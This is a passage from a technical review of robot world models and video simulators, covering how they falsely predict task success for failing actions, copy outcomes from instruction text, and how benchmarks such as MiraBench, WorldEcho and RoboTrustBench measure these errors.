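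Xu and colleagues also found trained models that behave much like h. They tested a released version of Cosmos Policy, which predicts actions, future images and the value of the result, on recorded action sequences from 40 episodes with a two-armed robot. Freezing the actions, reversing them or opening both grippers changed the predicted value of success by less than 0.01. They didn't run the altered actions, so the test measures how much the prediction depends on the actions, not how accurate it is.

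In another test, they did check the outcomes in a simulator. Of the 2,000 training records, 300 were failures. After further training on them, the model gave an average value of 0.602 to action sequences that failed and 0.605 to their successful counterparts. A dataset with 15% failures was therefore not enough to teach the model which actions fail.

A second proposition describes data that would penalize a predictor for ignoring the action. If the same context appears once with a successful action and once with a failing one, a predictor that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success. Its best choice is 50%, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on each record. With 100 such pairs among 2,000 records, this adds about 0.07 to the average loss. A predictor that uses the action can avoid most of that added loss.

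### Actions outside the demonstrations

WorldEcho, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests what happens when a model receives actions unlike those in its training data. It contains 1,750 action queries across 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Some queries repeat an expert's actions in the original scene. The others use expert actions replayed from a different starting state, slightly altered expert actions, actions from a learned policy, or actions sampled widely from the robot's possible movements. For each query, the researchers run the actions in a simulator and compare the result with the model's video.

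Their main measure is integrity-gated error. Each video must first pass checks for image quality, smooth motion, visible robot hands and intact arms. If it passes, its error is the average difference between the hands' paths in the generated video and in the simulator. This error combines position and rotation in metre-equivalent units and allows for differences in timing. A video that fails any check receives a fixed error of 0.3. If 95 of 100 videos pass with an error of 0.02 each and five fail, the average error is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.034, and the five failures contribute almost half of it.

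Chen and colleagues tested six models trained only on expert demonstrations. All six did worse on off-expert actions, with gated error rising by 0.022 to 0.048 metres. Gated error reflects both how far the hands stray from their path and whether the video passes visual checks. The path error alone rose by 0.010 to 0.035 metres, and the share of videos failing the checks rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Adding off-expert actions to the training set reduced the overall error for all six models, so missing data explain at least part of the problem.

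The path measure matched people's judgments fairly well. Across 40 clips, its rank correlation with human ratings of how well the motion followed the actions was −0.83, where −1 is a perfect match. The visual checks were more lenient and caught 50% to 80% of the clips that people rejected, depending on the check.

However, gated error does not measure optimism. A generated hand could follow the right path exactly while a cup wrongly sticks to it. Chen and colleagues give one example of a false success, in which a robot is supposed to empty a cup into a bin. In the simulator, the actions fail to pick up the cup, but the model's video shows the robot lifting it and pouring out its contents. They consider this consistent with a bias towards successful expert behaviour. But their models also receive a text instruction, so the example can't separate its effect from that of the training actions.

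Unfamiliar actions can also produce errors that don't look like success. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) tested five pretrained models on simulated grasps, many of them misaligned or mistimed, and compared their predictions of object motion with a baseline that repeats the first frame. The best model had only 10.4% less error than the baseline, and two models had more error than the baseline. One version of Cosmos 3 reduced the error for the gripper by 38% but the error for the object by only 3%, so it had learned much more about how the robot moves than about how the robot affects objects.

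In these predictions, objects tended to stay near their starting positions even when they were actually pushed or rotated. A video that shows a cup standing still when it would really tip over is wrong, but it does not show a false success. Some of the error may come from the unfamiliar look of the simulated images. Still, the result suggests that not every error on a failed grasp should be treated as optimism.

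### What the scene gives away

A model may not need an instruction to predict the usual task. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares robot policies trained with and without the instruction by their success rates on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, and on the four parts of LIBERO.

| Test | Success without instruction | Success with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
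| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In every LIBERO test except LIBERO-Goal, each scene goes with one task, so the policy can learn the task from the scene and reproduce what the demonstrators did there. In LIBERO-Goal, the same arrangement of objects can go with several tasks. A scene with a bowl, a stove and a drawer might go with "put bowl in drawer" or "put bowl on stove", so the policy needs the instruction.

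Lian and colleagues express this as a limit on information. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Once the image is known, the information that the instruction and the action share cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. If the image almost determines the instruction, that uncertainty is close to zero, and the instruction can add almost nothing about the action. The same limit holds with the future video in place of the action. A world model trained on such scenes could therefore learn to show a carton being lifted whenever a carton is on the table, and removing the text would not prevent it.

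These experiments tested policies, not video predictions. They also don't show that policies trained with instructions ignore the text, since the 97.4% on LIBERO-Goal would be impossible without it. The problem is more visible when someone requests a new task in a familiar scene.

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three world-action models on LIBERO-CF, which gives familiar LIBERO scenes a different but feasible goal. The study counted how often the robot achieved the new goal and how often it achieved the old one.

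| Model | Achieved the new goal | Achieved the old goal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 5.1% | 80.9% |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% | 60.5% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% | 48.1% |

On the original LIBERO tasks, the same models succeeded 89% to 96% of the time, so lack of skill can't explain most of this. Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern on a real robot. They trained the models on recordings of a robot pressing a red button and then asked for the green or blue one. Two of the three models failed all ten trials, and the third succeeded in four.

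The instruction does reach the network. Ji and colleagues isolated the part of OpenWAM's internal signals that changes with the requested object, and amplified it without retraining. On a subset of picking tasks, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 53.0%. They conclude that a stronger signal from the usual task in that scene normally overrides the signal from the instruction.

Ji and colleagues scored what the robot did, so their results provide little direct evidence about the videos these models generate. But if a model carries out its usual task whatever the text requests, the text probably isn't why it falsely predicts success at that task. Goal text is therefore one of several sources of optimism, and it probably has the most influence in scenes like those of LIBERO-Goal, where the image doesn't determine the task.

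## Copying the outcome from the instruction

A model that receives an instruction can sometimes give the right answer without using the image or the action. If every recording captioned "move the red block to the left of the blue one" ends with the red block on the left, the model can predict the final arrangement from the words alone. Instruction leakage is the error of copying the answer from the goal text instead of working it out from the scene and the action.

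Wang and colleagues, whose simulated table was the earlier example of goal-free planning, came across this error in July 2026. They were studying whether a small world model represents spatial relations better when it stores explicit coordinates for objects, and they found that their best score came almost entirely from the text.

### The tabletop and the model

Each scene shows four coloured shapes on a flat board. One is the target and another is the reference. The target counts as left of, right of, above or below the reference, depending on the direction in which they are furthest apart, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. An action pushes the target, and a fixed rule computes where it ends up. The instruction follows a template, such as "move the red square to the left of the blue circle". The researchers could make a scene harder by adding duplicates of the named shapes, so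 that the instruction no longer identified a single object. Most of their main results come from scenes with a medium level of this ambiguity.

The model's encoder compresses the image into a latent state (a list of numbers that summarises the scene) and extracts coordinates for the target and the reference. A predictor then uses the latent state, the coordinates and the push to estimate the new latent state and coordinates, without generating video. In the main version, the predictor also receives the instruction.

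To score a prediction, the researchers compare the predicted positions of the target and the reference. If the target is mostly to the left, the prediction counts as "left". They apply the same rule to the coordinates that the encoder extracts from the current image, before any prediction. The encoder never receives the instruction, so this score measures only the model's perception of the image.

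### Withholding and changing the instruction

Given the instruction, the model predicted the correct relation 90% of the time, averaged over three training runs. Its accuracy hardly varied between unambiguous scenes and the most ambiguous ones, which is suspicious because duplicates ought to make the task harder. When the researchers blanked out the instruction and kept the same images, accuracy fell to 27%, close to chance. From the current image alone, the model got the relation right only 37% of the time, so it had barely learned to locate the shapes.

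Blanking the text is inconclusive by itself, since a network that has always received an instruction might do badly without one simply because the input is unfamiliar. A further test therefore used a counterfactual instruction, which named a relation other than the true one. Across 256 scenes, the predicted positions matched the false instruction 94.5% of the time and the true scene 2.3% of the time. In one example, the target is below the reference, but the model places it on the left, as the false instruction specifies.

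Wang and colleagues also checked that the test works. On a version of it, a model they had deliberately built to copy scored 0.97, and a model given no instruction scored 0.03. They warn that the choice of images also affects results. One encoder appeared to be 35% accurate on newly drawn scenes, but was 84% accurate on images from the dataset it was trained on. The false-instruction test used newly drawn scenes. The researchers think this did not affect it, but unfamiliar images could have made the scene a little harder to use and so led the model to rely more on the text.

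The model copied the outcome from the instruction because of how it had learned the task. Wang and colleagues note in their limitations section that the instruction was correlated with the relation already present in the scene. In training, the text therefore worked much like an accurate caption, and copying it was an easy way to reduce the loss. Bayes' rule does not explain the copying, because the pushes are deterministic.

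Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a signal that happens to predict the answer in its training data and neglects the one it was meant to use. Models that answer questions about images are a familiar example. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2015), a model that saw only the question got 17.15% of answers right, and the best version that also saw the image got 19.43%. People guessing without the image got 7.86%, so the question-only model had learned regularities in the dataset that people didn't know.

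*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes models that call a plate white because most plates in the training questions are white. It introduced test sets whose most common answers differ from those in training, so a model that relies on the common training answers does badly. The false instruction in Wang and colleagues' study serves the same purpose. Newer models still use the shortcut. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports that a range of old and recent models scored 49% to 60% on its questions without the image and 57% to 94% with it.

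The analogy is imperfect because a question about a plate only makes "white" likely, while the tabletop instruction states the answer. This difference probably helps explain why the copying was nearly total in the tabletop case.

### When the model copies

Wang and colleagues argue that leakage occurs when the text names the quantity being scored, and that leakage is essentially independent of how well the other inputs predict that quantity. The evidence is better for the first claim than for the second.

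They tested the first claim in two environments built by other researchers. One of them, BabyAI, is a simple grid world. In the level they used, the instruction states whether an object is on the agent's left or right, and the model is scored on whether it predicts the correct side. The model was always correct when the instruction was true. When the instruction was false, the model always followed it instead of the scene. A model that saw only the scene reached 86%, so the scene was usually enough to predict the side. But copying the instruction was correct 100% of the time in training, so training favored copying.

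Language-Table is a block-pushing environment from Google with instructions such as "push the blue cube towards the red moon". The researchers scored the direction in which the cube should move, which the words alone don't give because it depends on where the blocks are. After training on 46,426 recorded steps, the model showed no leakage. However, its prediction error was almost identical to that of a model without the instruction, so the text contributed almost nothing.

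The researchers then added a word that named the direction. They measured leakage by how closely the predicted movement matched the direction in the false instruction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The score rose, as predicted, but only from about 0 to 0.17, far below the 0.97 of the model built to copy. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to the blocks' tiny movements in each step, about a tenth the size of those on the tabletop, which make the measure unreliable.

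Naming the outcome in the instruction is probably not enough to make a model copy it. If a dataset keeps its failures along with the original instructions, a model that copies the outcome will be wrong on every failure, and training will penalise it. How well copying works in training therefore depends on the recordings as well as the wording. Wang and colleagues could have tested this directly by varying how often the instructed outcome occurred, but they did not.

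Ordinary robot instructions often meet both conditions. *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026) notes that "pick up the cup" specifies an outcome but not the trajectory. A developer who scores the video by whether the robot picks up the cup is scoring the outcome stated in the instruction. Most robot datasets also contain mainly successes. Wang and colleagues' account therefore predicts leakage in many text-and-action simulators, although they did not test one.

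#### Weakening the action

The second claim concerns competition between inputs. The researchers tested whether a model copies the text only when the action input carries little information. They scaled the action input down to half and then to zero, and measured leakage with the same direction score.

| Setting | Full action | Half action | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | 0.975 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
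| Language-Table, original instructions | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Language-Table, direction word added | 0.174 | 0.161 | 0.032 |

Weakening the action never increased leakage by any meaningful amount. Wang and colleagues conclude that competition with the action does not explain the copying.

The table supports a narrower conclusion, that a model can copy the text even when it has full information about the action. On the tabletop, the score was already 0.975 out of a possible 1 with the full action, so better action data might not fix the problem. That score also left almost no room for an increase, and the original Language-Table instructions contained nothing to copy. Only the last row left room for leakage to grow, and there it fell. The researchers first suspected that the movements had become too small to measure, but their size hadn't changed, so the fall is still unexplained.

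The experiment also weakened the action but not the image, and other work suggests that the image matters a lot. The last section described world-action models that kept doing a scene's usual task when instructed to do a different one. Ji and colleagues also trained one of those models, OpenWAM, on new recordings in which the same starting image appeared with different instructions and different behaviour. The model could no longer infer the task from the image, so it had to use the text. On new scenes of this kind, its success rate rose from 11% to 48%.

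Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Velocity Steering for World Action Models*, tested how much Fast-WAM relies on its text instruction and its camera images. The model learns from video but generates only actions when it controls a robot. With the right inputs, it completed about 92% of simulated two-armed tasks. When they replaced the instruction with one from another task, it still completed the original task 25.1% of the time. When they replaced the camera images instead, it succeeded only 1.5% of the time, so the text clearly mattered, but less than the images.

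Both studies measured a robot's behaviour, so they don't contradict Wang and colleagues' result on predicted positions. But they make it unlikely that a model's reliance on text is generally unaffected by its other inputs.

### Taking the goal out of the predictor

Wang and colleagues' remedy is the goal-free design, in which the instruction enters only the planner's cost function. During training, they also corrected the coordinates that the encoder reads from the current image, so the model had to learn where the shapes were.

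Averaged over three training runs, the new model predicted the relation correctly 88% of the time, with or without the instruction. The instruction never reaches the predictor, so the two figures had to match. But the 88% accuracy shows that the model can get the relation from the image almost as often as the original model got it by copying the instruction.

Both changes seem to be necessary. A model that never received the instruction but lacked the extra training on coordinates was right only about half the time. A model that had the extra training but still received the instruction scored 93%, which fell to 62% when the instruction was removed. Its accuracy on the shapes in the current image was high, at 86%, but it still relied partly on the instruction.

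The 88% applies only to medium ambiguity. The researchers trained a separate goal-free model at each level, with one run per level, and these models scored 68% with no duplicates, 87% at medium ambiguity and 42% at the highest level. The ability did not transfer between levels. Another model with the extra coordinate training could read the relation from the current image 86% of the time at medium ambiguity, but only 26% to 33% of the time at every other level, including the supposedly easier scenes without duplicates.

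#### What happened in control

The control test is closer to what a robot developer needs. Each trial starts with a scene where the requested relation does not hold, and the planner described earlier tries to bring it about. These are the success rates at medium ambiguity.

| How the planner predicts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model trained without the instruction | 0.30 |
| Goal-free model with coordinate training (the fix) | 0.29 |
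| Model trained with the instruction and coordinate training | 0.22 |
| Model trained with the instruction | 0.14 |
| Same model, with the instruction also supplied during planning | 0.03 |
| Random pushes | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| True dynamics (the oracle) | 0.71 to 0.79 |

The figures for the learned models are averages over three training runs, and in every run the goal-free model beat both models trained with the instruction.

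Supplying the instruction during planning made the planner no better than random pushes. As with the two grips, the planner can't choose between pushes if the model predicts that every one will succeed. These predictions also show false success more clearly than the 90% accuracy does, because the requested relation did not hold at the start and most pushes would not have produced it.

Withholding the text during planning helped, but only up to 0.14. The network had relied on the instruction during training and learned too little about the scene to do well without it. Leaving the text blank therefore may not repair a text-conditioned simulator. Models trained for classifier-free guidance may do better, since their training regularly removes the text, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

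The fixed model was no better at moving the target than the simplest baseline, the model that had never received an instruction, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The fixed model predicted the relation correctly 88% of the time and the baseline only about half the time, so better accuracy on this score did not improve planning.

Both were also far below the oracle. The researchers attribute the gap to errors in the predicted dynamics. They trained the predictor one step at a time, so its errors build up over several steps, and it underestimates how far a push moves the target. Removing the goal prevents the model from copying the answer but doesn't correct these errors.

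A predictor can still take language as input without being given the goal. In *LaLa-World*, Song, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor that reads text such as "move 2 left and 4 up". To plan, they convert each candidate action into words like these and compare the predicted result with an image of the goal. The predictor never receives the goal, so it can't copy it. On five simulated tasks, one jointly trained model averaged 72.1% success, compared with 64.6% for the best of the earlier models, which were trained separately for each domain. However, some of the training data is captioned videos and image edits, in which the text does describe the result, so the model might well show a goal being reached if it were given that goal in words instead of an action.

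Another option is to keep a text-conditioned predictor for proposing futures and a separate one for checking them, which a later section covers.

### Do released models copy?

Wang and colleagues studied small synthetic scenes, with no 3D objects or real camera images. They repeated the main accuracy and control results over three training runs, but the 94.5% figure and the comparison across ambiguity levels come from single runs. They also did not test a model released by others. They say they could find no world model with public weights that conditions its predictor on language, and they call testing one the key remaining step.

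That statement holds only for a narrow meaning of "world model". In May 2026, Yang and colleagues had already evaluated Wan 2.1 and Wan 2.2, two open-weight models that generate video from an image and text. In June, *Cosmos 3* (2026) announced the release of trained models that handle language, images, video and actions in a single architecture. Wang and colleagues may have meant compact models like their own, which predict latent states from actions. They name one published design of that kind that feeds language features into its predictor, ThinkJEPA. They class it as exposed to leakage but did not test it.

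More world models have become available since then. *WorldPhy* (2026) tested 13 of them, including Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and Cosmos 3, on 300 tasks, each consisting of an instruction and a starting image. It did not vary the original instructions, so it measured how plausible the videos were but not how much of the outcome came from the text.

Text-only models are poor subjects for this test, because showing the requested outcome may be the correct response. They also don't follow the text reliably. When Yang and colleagues described a failure in the prompt, the videos preserved it in 31% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. *SG-WAM* (2026) tests unfamiliar instructions and shows a baseline model's video of a robot putting a bottle on the stove when the text asked for the microwave. The paper attributes this to the model drifting towards the most noticeable object. This is the reverse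 of leakage, but the evidence is only a couple of examples.

Testing whether a simulator copies the outcome from the instruction requires one that receives both text and action commands. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a simulator, Dianjing, by adding a robot-action input to MiniMax H3, a video model with 33 billion parameters. *Most of the Way There*, their paper on it, notes that the same instruction to grasp an object can end in success, a missed contact or no movement, depending on how the robot carries it out. Adding the actions raised the model's average agreement with recordings of real robots from 38.7 to 52.7 out of 100, so the actions supplied information that the image and text lacked. The experiments vary how actions enter the network, which noise levels the training emphasises and how the model remembers earlier frames, but they don't vary the text, so they don't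 show how much it influences the predicted outcome.

Other developers have changed the inputs of their simulators, but not in ways that isolate the effect of the text. *WALL-SS* (2026) keeps the image and instruction fixed and changes only the commands. The generated robot follows the new commands, which shows that the model uses them, but the video can still show the wrong outcome for the object when the hand moves correctly. *EA-WM* (2026) keeps the first image and replaces both the text and the robot's path with those of another task, so either input could be responsible for the change in the video.

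None of these studies does for a released simulator what Wang and colleagues did for their own. A direct test would start from commands known to fail on a real robot, such as a weak grip on a milk carton. Changing only the text, the tester would generate many videos with "lift the carton", with "leave the carton on the table", and with no text, then compare how often the carton rises.

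## Tests on actions that fail and instructions that cannot be carried out

A tester can check whether a simulator invents successes by giving it motor commands that should fail or an instruction that conflicts with the scene. Yang and colleagues mainly used failing commands in MiraBench, the source of the weak apple grip and milk carton examples described earlier. They found signs of false success even in models driven by motor commands instead of text. Their scores need careful reading because the automatic judge that produced them measured something slightly different from what their formula defines.

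### Commands altered to fail

MiraBench defines optimism bias as

OB = E[Y(v̂, g) | Y(v*, g) = 0]

Here g is the goal, v̂ is the video the model generates from an altered action sequence, and v* is what would really happen. Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. E averages over starting scenes, goals and alterations, and the condition after the bar restricts the average to sequences that really fail. If a model shows success for 30 of 40 failing sequences, its optimism bias is 0.75 and its failure preservation is 25%.

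The researchers altered successful sequences in six ways. The last column of the table gives the share of videos, across four models, in which human annotators saw the model at least mildly ignore the alteration.

| Alteration | Change to the commands | Expected failure | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | Hand commands halved from 40% of the way through | Object slips | 66% |
| Early release | Hand commands cut to 2% while the robot carries the object | Object falls on the way | 62% |
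| Carry slip | Hand commands run early by a quarter of the sequence | Hand opens too soon | 50% |
| Oscillation | Three cycles of shaking added to both arms | No stable grasp | 73% |
| Wrist tilt | Both wrists turned by 0.8 radians, about 46° | Hand meets the object at a bad angle | 35% |
| Overshoot | Arm commands enlarged by 30% during the approach | Hand misses the object | 73% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that a weak grip is hard for a model to register because it leaves the arm's path unchanged. The low figure for wrist tilt fits this explanation, since a bent wrist is easy to see, but overshoot does not, because it changes the arm's path and models still ignored it most often. Each task used the weak grip, the early release and only one of the other four, so the rates for those four come from fewer videos.

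The benchmark covers 12 model configurations. Six receive a starting image and motor commands, and six receive a starting image and text. "GR1" in a name means the model had further training on recordings of the GR-1 humanoid robot. Task completion is the percentage of tasks the model shows succeeding when it gets the unaltered input.

| Model | Driven by | Task completion | Failure preservation |
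|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Commands | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Commands | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Commands | 68.0 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 54.0 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 76.0 | 30.8 |
| Wan2.1 14B | Text | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Wan2.2 5B | Text | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96.0 | 56.4 |
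| WanX | Text | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100.0 | 35.9 |

Every command-driven model preserved failure less than half the time, so goal text does not seem necessary for the error. This conclusion is slightly less certain because the Cosmos models may have had a text input that the researchers left blank, as their training description names a text encoder. But a blank input could not have specified which outcome to show.

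The further training on GR-1 recordings raised the smaller DreamDojo model's task completion from 14% to 92% but lowered its failure preservation from 48.7% to 23.1%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to training data made up mostly of successes. A larger network did not help, since the 14B model scored 12.8% on failure preservation both before and after the same kind of training.

These percentages match counts out of about 39 videos per model, so each video is worth about 2.6 percentage points. The 2B model's fall of ten videos is more than chance would usually produce. After the further training, the 2B and 14B models differ by only four videos, which chance could easily explain.

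### What the judge measured

The judge was InternVL3-78B, a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images). For the command-driven models, it compared the original prediction, on the left, with the altered one, on the right, at seven moments from the last fifth of each clip. It answered whether the object was in the same place or condition on both sides. If most answers were "same", the altered video counted as biased. The judge never had to say whether the task had succeeded.

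Its score therefore measures what Xu and colleagues call failure insensitivity, which is the same as optimism bias only if the original video shows a success. If the original commands already fail in the video, and the altered commands would fail in the same way, the judge counts a correct prediction as biased.

Before the GR-1 training, DreamDojo 14B completed only 18% of tasks with good commands, yet the judge labeled it biased on 87% of the altered commands. It is unlikely to have shown success so much more often with altered commands than with good ones, so many of the videos labeled biased probably show the same failure with both commands.

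The human labels avoid this problem because annotators judged separately whether the model had ignored the alteration and whether the altered video still showed success. These were two of the 18 questions they answered for each pair of videos. For DreamDojo-GR1 2B, annotators judged that the model ignored the alteration in 83.3% of 30 videos and showed a false success in 60.0%. The 60.0% is the closest measurement to the benchmark's own formula and the best evidence in MiraBench that a model driven by motor commands predicts false successes. One annotator rated each video, and a tenth of the videos received a second check.

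The same distinction explains an apparent contradiction about Happy Horse, a closed commercial model. Its bias rate is 62.1% in the pilot study's text but 35.7% in the table beside it. According to the paper's appendix, 62.1% of the videos ignored the alteration and 37.9% showed a false success. The table's 35.7% is close to the second figure, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The right figure for optimism bias as defined above is 37.9%.

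#### The best score

Wan2.1 has by far the highest failure preservation, at 87.2%, but its videos may have been too poor to show a recognizable success. In the pilot study, annotators found only 6.9% of them physically plausible. In one example, the robot fails completely even with the original prompt, so there was no success to carry over. Poor videos can also raise the score directly, because if two of them differ by accident, the judge answers "different" and the model is credited with preserving the failure.

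The appendix contradicts this, describing Wan2.1 as the most reliable of three models. It gives Wan2.1 the highest visual quality score, 3.52, while the pilot table gives it the lowest, 0.48. For all three models that appear in both tables, the two quality scores add up to exactly 4, so one table almost certainly reverses the scale. The low plausibility figure and the failed example both suggest that the error is in the appendix.

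The human bias rates for Wan2.1 also conflict, so none of them is safe to rely on. The rate is 50.0% in the pilot table, 3.4% in the appendix, and roughly 30% based on a breakdown by alteration.

#### Did the actions really fail?

Yang and colleagues state that each alteration necessarily prevents the task from succeeding, but they report no runs of the altered commands. When Xu and colleagues ran altered commands in simulation, more than half still completed the task. If half of MiraBench's altered sequences would also succeed, a perfect simulator would score only about 50% on failure preservation, and a score of 87% would mean that a simulator predicts failure too often.

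Some surviving grasps are plausible because the commands specify joint positions rather than force. Halving the hand commands moves the fingers towards the middle of their range, and whether an apple then falls out depends on its size and how it sits in the hand.

### Prompts that describe the failure

For the text-driven models, a language model described each alteration in words and annotators checked the prompts. The prompt for the early release describes the robot letting go of the apple before reaching the crate. A model that then shows the apple falling has followed its instructions, so its score is little evidence of whether it could predict the fall from the robot's actions.

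Other prompts have the opposite effect on the score. In the wrist-tilt prompt, the robot moves the unstable apple "to place it into the bottom shelf". In the overshoot prompt, the hand goes past the object and then corrects its position to grasp it. A model that follows these prompts shows a success, which the benchmark counts as bias.

Happy Horse's results vary partly with this wording. It ignored the alteration in 40% of early releases, where the prompt states the failure, and in 70% of weak grips, where the prompt mentions only a force of 0.1 newton. The figure was 100% for wrist tilt, overshoot and carry slip, although the carry slip prompt says the object slips. These three figures seem to come from only one or two videos each, so they are weak evidence.

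The two versions of Cosmos-GR1 14B offer a closer comparison because they use the same network. The model preserved the failure in 15.4% of cases when given motor commands and in 30.8% when given text. The gap is only about six videos, and part of it may arise because the text reveals the failure.

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving the outcome out of the prompt. The benchmark has 319 pairs of prompts, based on real frames from driving and robot recordings. The prompts in a pair describe the same scene but differ in one physical detail, such as whether a gripper closes before or after it reaches an object. The model has to predict that the first gripper misses and the second grasps the object.

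A vision-language model then checks whether each video follows its prompt, obeys physics and keeps the scene stable, and whether the two endings differ as they should. None of the nine models scored above 52% on the paired measure, and the four open ones scored around 28%. Scores were highest for changes in force or speed, at 40.4%, and lowest for changes in surface friction, at 14.2%. Cai and colleagues think the models do better when the result is visually dramatic, whether or not the physics is simpler.

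These scores show that many models miss the consequences of a described action when the prompt doesn't name them. They don't measure optimism, because a model can fail a pair by showing two failures or by moving the camera. MiraBench's text scores would probably have been lower with prompts that leave out the consequences.

### Failures confirmed in a simulator

Running the same actions in a conventional physics simulator shows whether they fail. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports this test on three two-armed tasks, each with an easy and a hard version. Four robot policies generated 240 action sequences. People judged the outcomes in the generated videos, and the researchers compared those judgments with the simulator's results.

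For the baseline world model, the best straight-line fit was

predicted success rate = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087

When a policy never succeeds, this gives a predicted success rate of 8.7%. When a policy succeeds 90% of the time, the predicted rate is 91%. The errors are therefore largest for policies that usually fail, and *DreamTrue* attributes them to the model predicting completed tasks after failed grasps.

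This bias is much smaller than the 60% that annotators found in DreamDojo-GR1 2B. The actions may explain some of the difference, since those here came from working policies and MiraBench's were deliberate distortions of good sequences. The models and their training data differ too. Comparing average rates can also hide errors, because a success predicted as a failure cancels a failure predicted as a success. This can't happen when every action fails, so 8.7% is a fair estimate for that case, provided the straight line still fits there.

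In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) caused failures by changing the scene instead of the commands. They moved, turned or resized an object until a policy that had been succeeding began to fail, then checked whether seven world models reproduced the decline. The policy chose each action from the latest frame, which came from the world model in one run and from the simulator in the other.

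On one set of two-armed tasks, the models understated how much the success rate changed in 95.2% of their responses. For example, if moving a basket cut a policy's success rate from 80% to 20%, a typical model might show a fall from 75% to 60%. A developer would then conclude that the policy can cope with the new position.

A model can correctly predict that a robot will fail but show the wrong kind of failure. In one example, the real robot tries to pick up a cloth and drops it, while in the generated video it reaches for the basket instead. Fixing the first failure would require a better grip, while fixing the second would require choosing the right object. On the same two-armed tasks, the models' estimates of how often each kind of failure occurred were off by an average of 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found that even the model that best tracked overall success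 rates did poorly at showing the stage at which each policy fails.

### Instructions that do not fit the scene

A robot can't follow an instruction to pick up a white cup if there isn't one on the table, and we can tell this without running the action. *RoboTrustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used instructions like this to test seven models that generate video from an image and text. The benchmark contains 1,207 image-instruction pairs built from DROID recordings, including 228 in which the instruction conflicts with the image or asks for something physically impossible.

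These 228 pairs fall into six kinds. The instruction may name an absent object, give an object the wrong colour or another wrong attribute, or give the wrong location for it. It may also call for an arrangement that the geometry rules out, a goal inconsistent with the scene, or an interaction that cannot work. One instruction is for the robot to put a blue object from the sink into a closed cabinet.

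Three people rated each sampled video from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and the researchers rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. The table compares ordinary instructions with impossible ones.

| Model | Completion, ordinary | Completion, impossible | Realism, ordinary | Realism, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.6 | 0.842 | 0.725 | 0.608 | 0.374 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.650 | 0.633 | 0.425 | 0.258 |
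| Cosmos 14B | 0.658 | 0.504 | 0.517 | 0.347 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.333 | 0.190 |
| Cosmos 2B | 0.750 | 0.483 | 0.408 | 0.303 |
| LingBot-World | 0.600 | 0.396 | 0.567 | 0.426 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.683 | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.386 |

The completion score measures how fully the video shows what the instruction asked for, and under the rating guide, raters disregard whether it is physically plausible. A high score is good for an ordinary instruction, but for an impossible one it means that the video showed something that could not happen in that scene. Kling, the most capable model at ordinary tasks, also showed impossible ones most fully. Its score of 0.725 on them is close to the 0.75 that the guide describes as a largely completed task.

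Wan2.2's completion score fell the most, but that doesn't necessarily show better judgment, because its realism also fell, from 0.500 to 0.386. A video of a robot that searches for a missing cup and gives up could look perfectly real, so Wan2.2 probably often distorted the scene and still didn't finish the task.

The ordinary scores are also less certain than the others. The raters saw ten pairs from each of 18 subcategories, which seems to leave only ten ordinary videos per model, compared with 60 impossible ones. Veo's drop from 0.650 to 0.633 is far too small to interpret with so few videos. The two groups also used different scenes and tasks, so the drops reflect more than the conflict in the instruction.

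#### Where the missing objects come from

When the instruction mentioned a white cup that wasn't in the scene, both Kling and Cosmos 14B made one appear and moved it. The starting image fixes how a video begins but doesn't determine what may appear later. Adding a cup makes the video match the text, which training on captioned videos rewards, and nothing in the training penalizes the model for contradicting the first frame in this way. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that training rewards realism and agreement with the prompt without teaching models to check whether a task is feasible. They add that the networks may have no explicit way to track which objects exist.

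Models also add things that the text doesn't mention. In a small test with 20 ordinary instructions, Wan2.2 showed a human hand doing the task in 75% of videos, although the starting image contained a robot arm. HunyuanVideo did so in 55%. When the researchers added "use the robotic arm to" to the instruction, the shares fell to 10% for Wan2.2 and zero for HunyuanVideo. The main test used this longer wording, so the scores in the table already reflect the improvement.

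In *WFM-Eval*, Khose, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related problem under ordinary instructions. They compared generated videos with real recordings and counted objects that appeared from nothing or vanished too early. These error counts distinguished five video models more clearly than measures of realism or smooth timing did.

Among the RoboTrustBench videos that raters judged nearly or fully complete, those generated from impossible instructions scored lower on realism and on agreement with the starting image. So a careful viewer can often tell that something is wrong.

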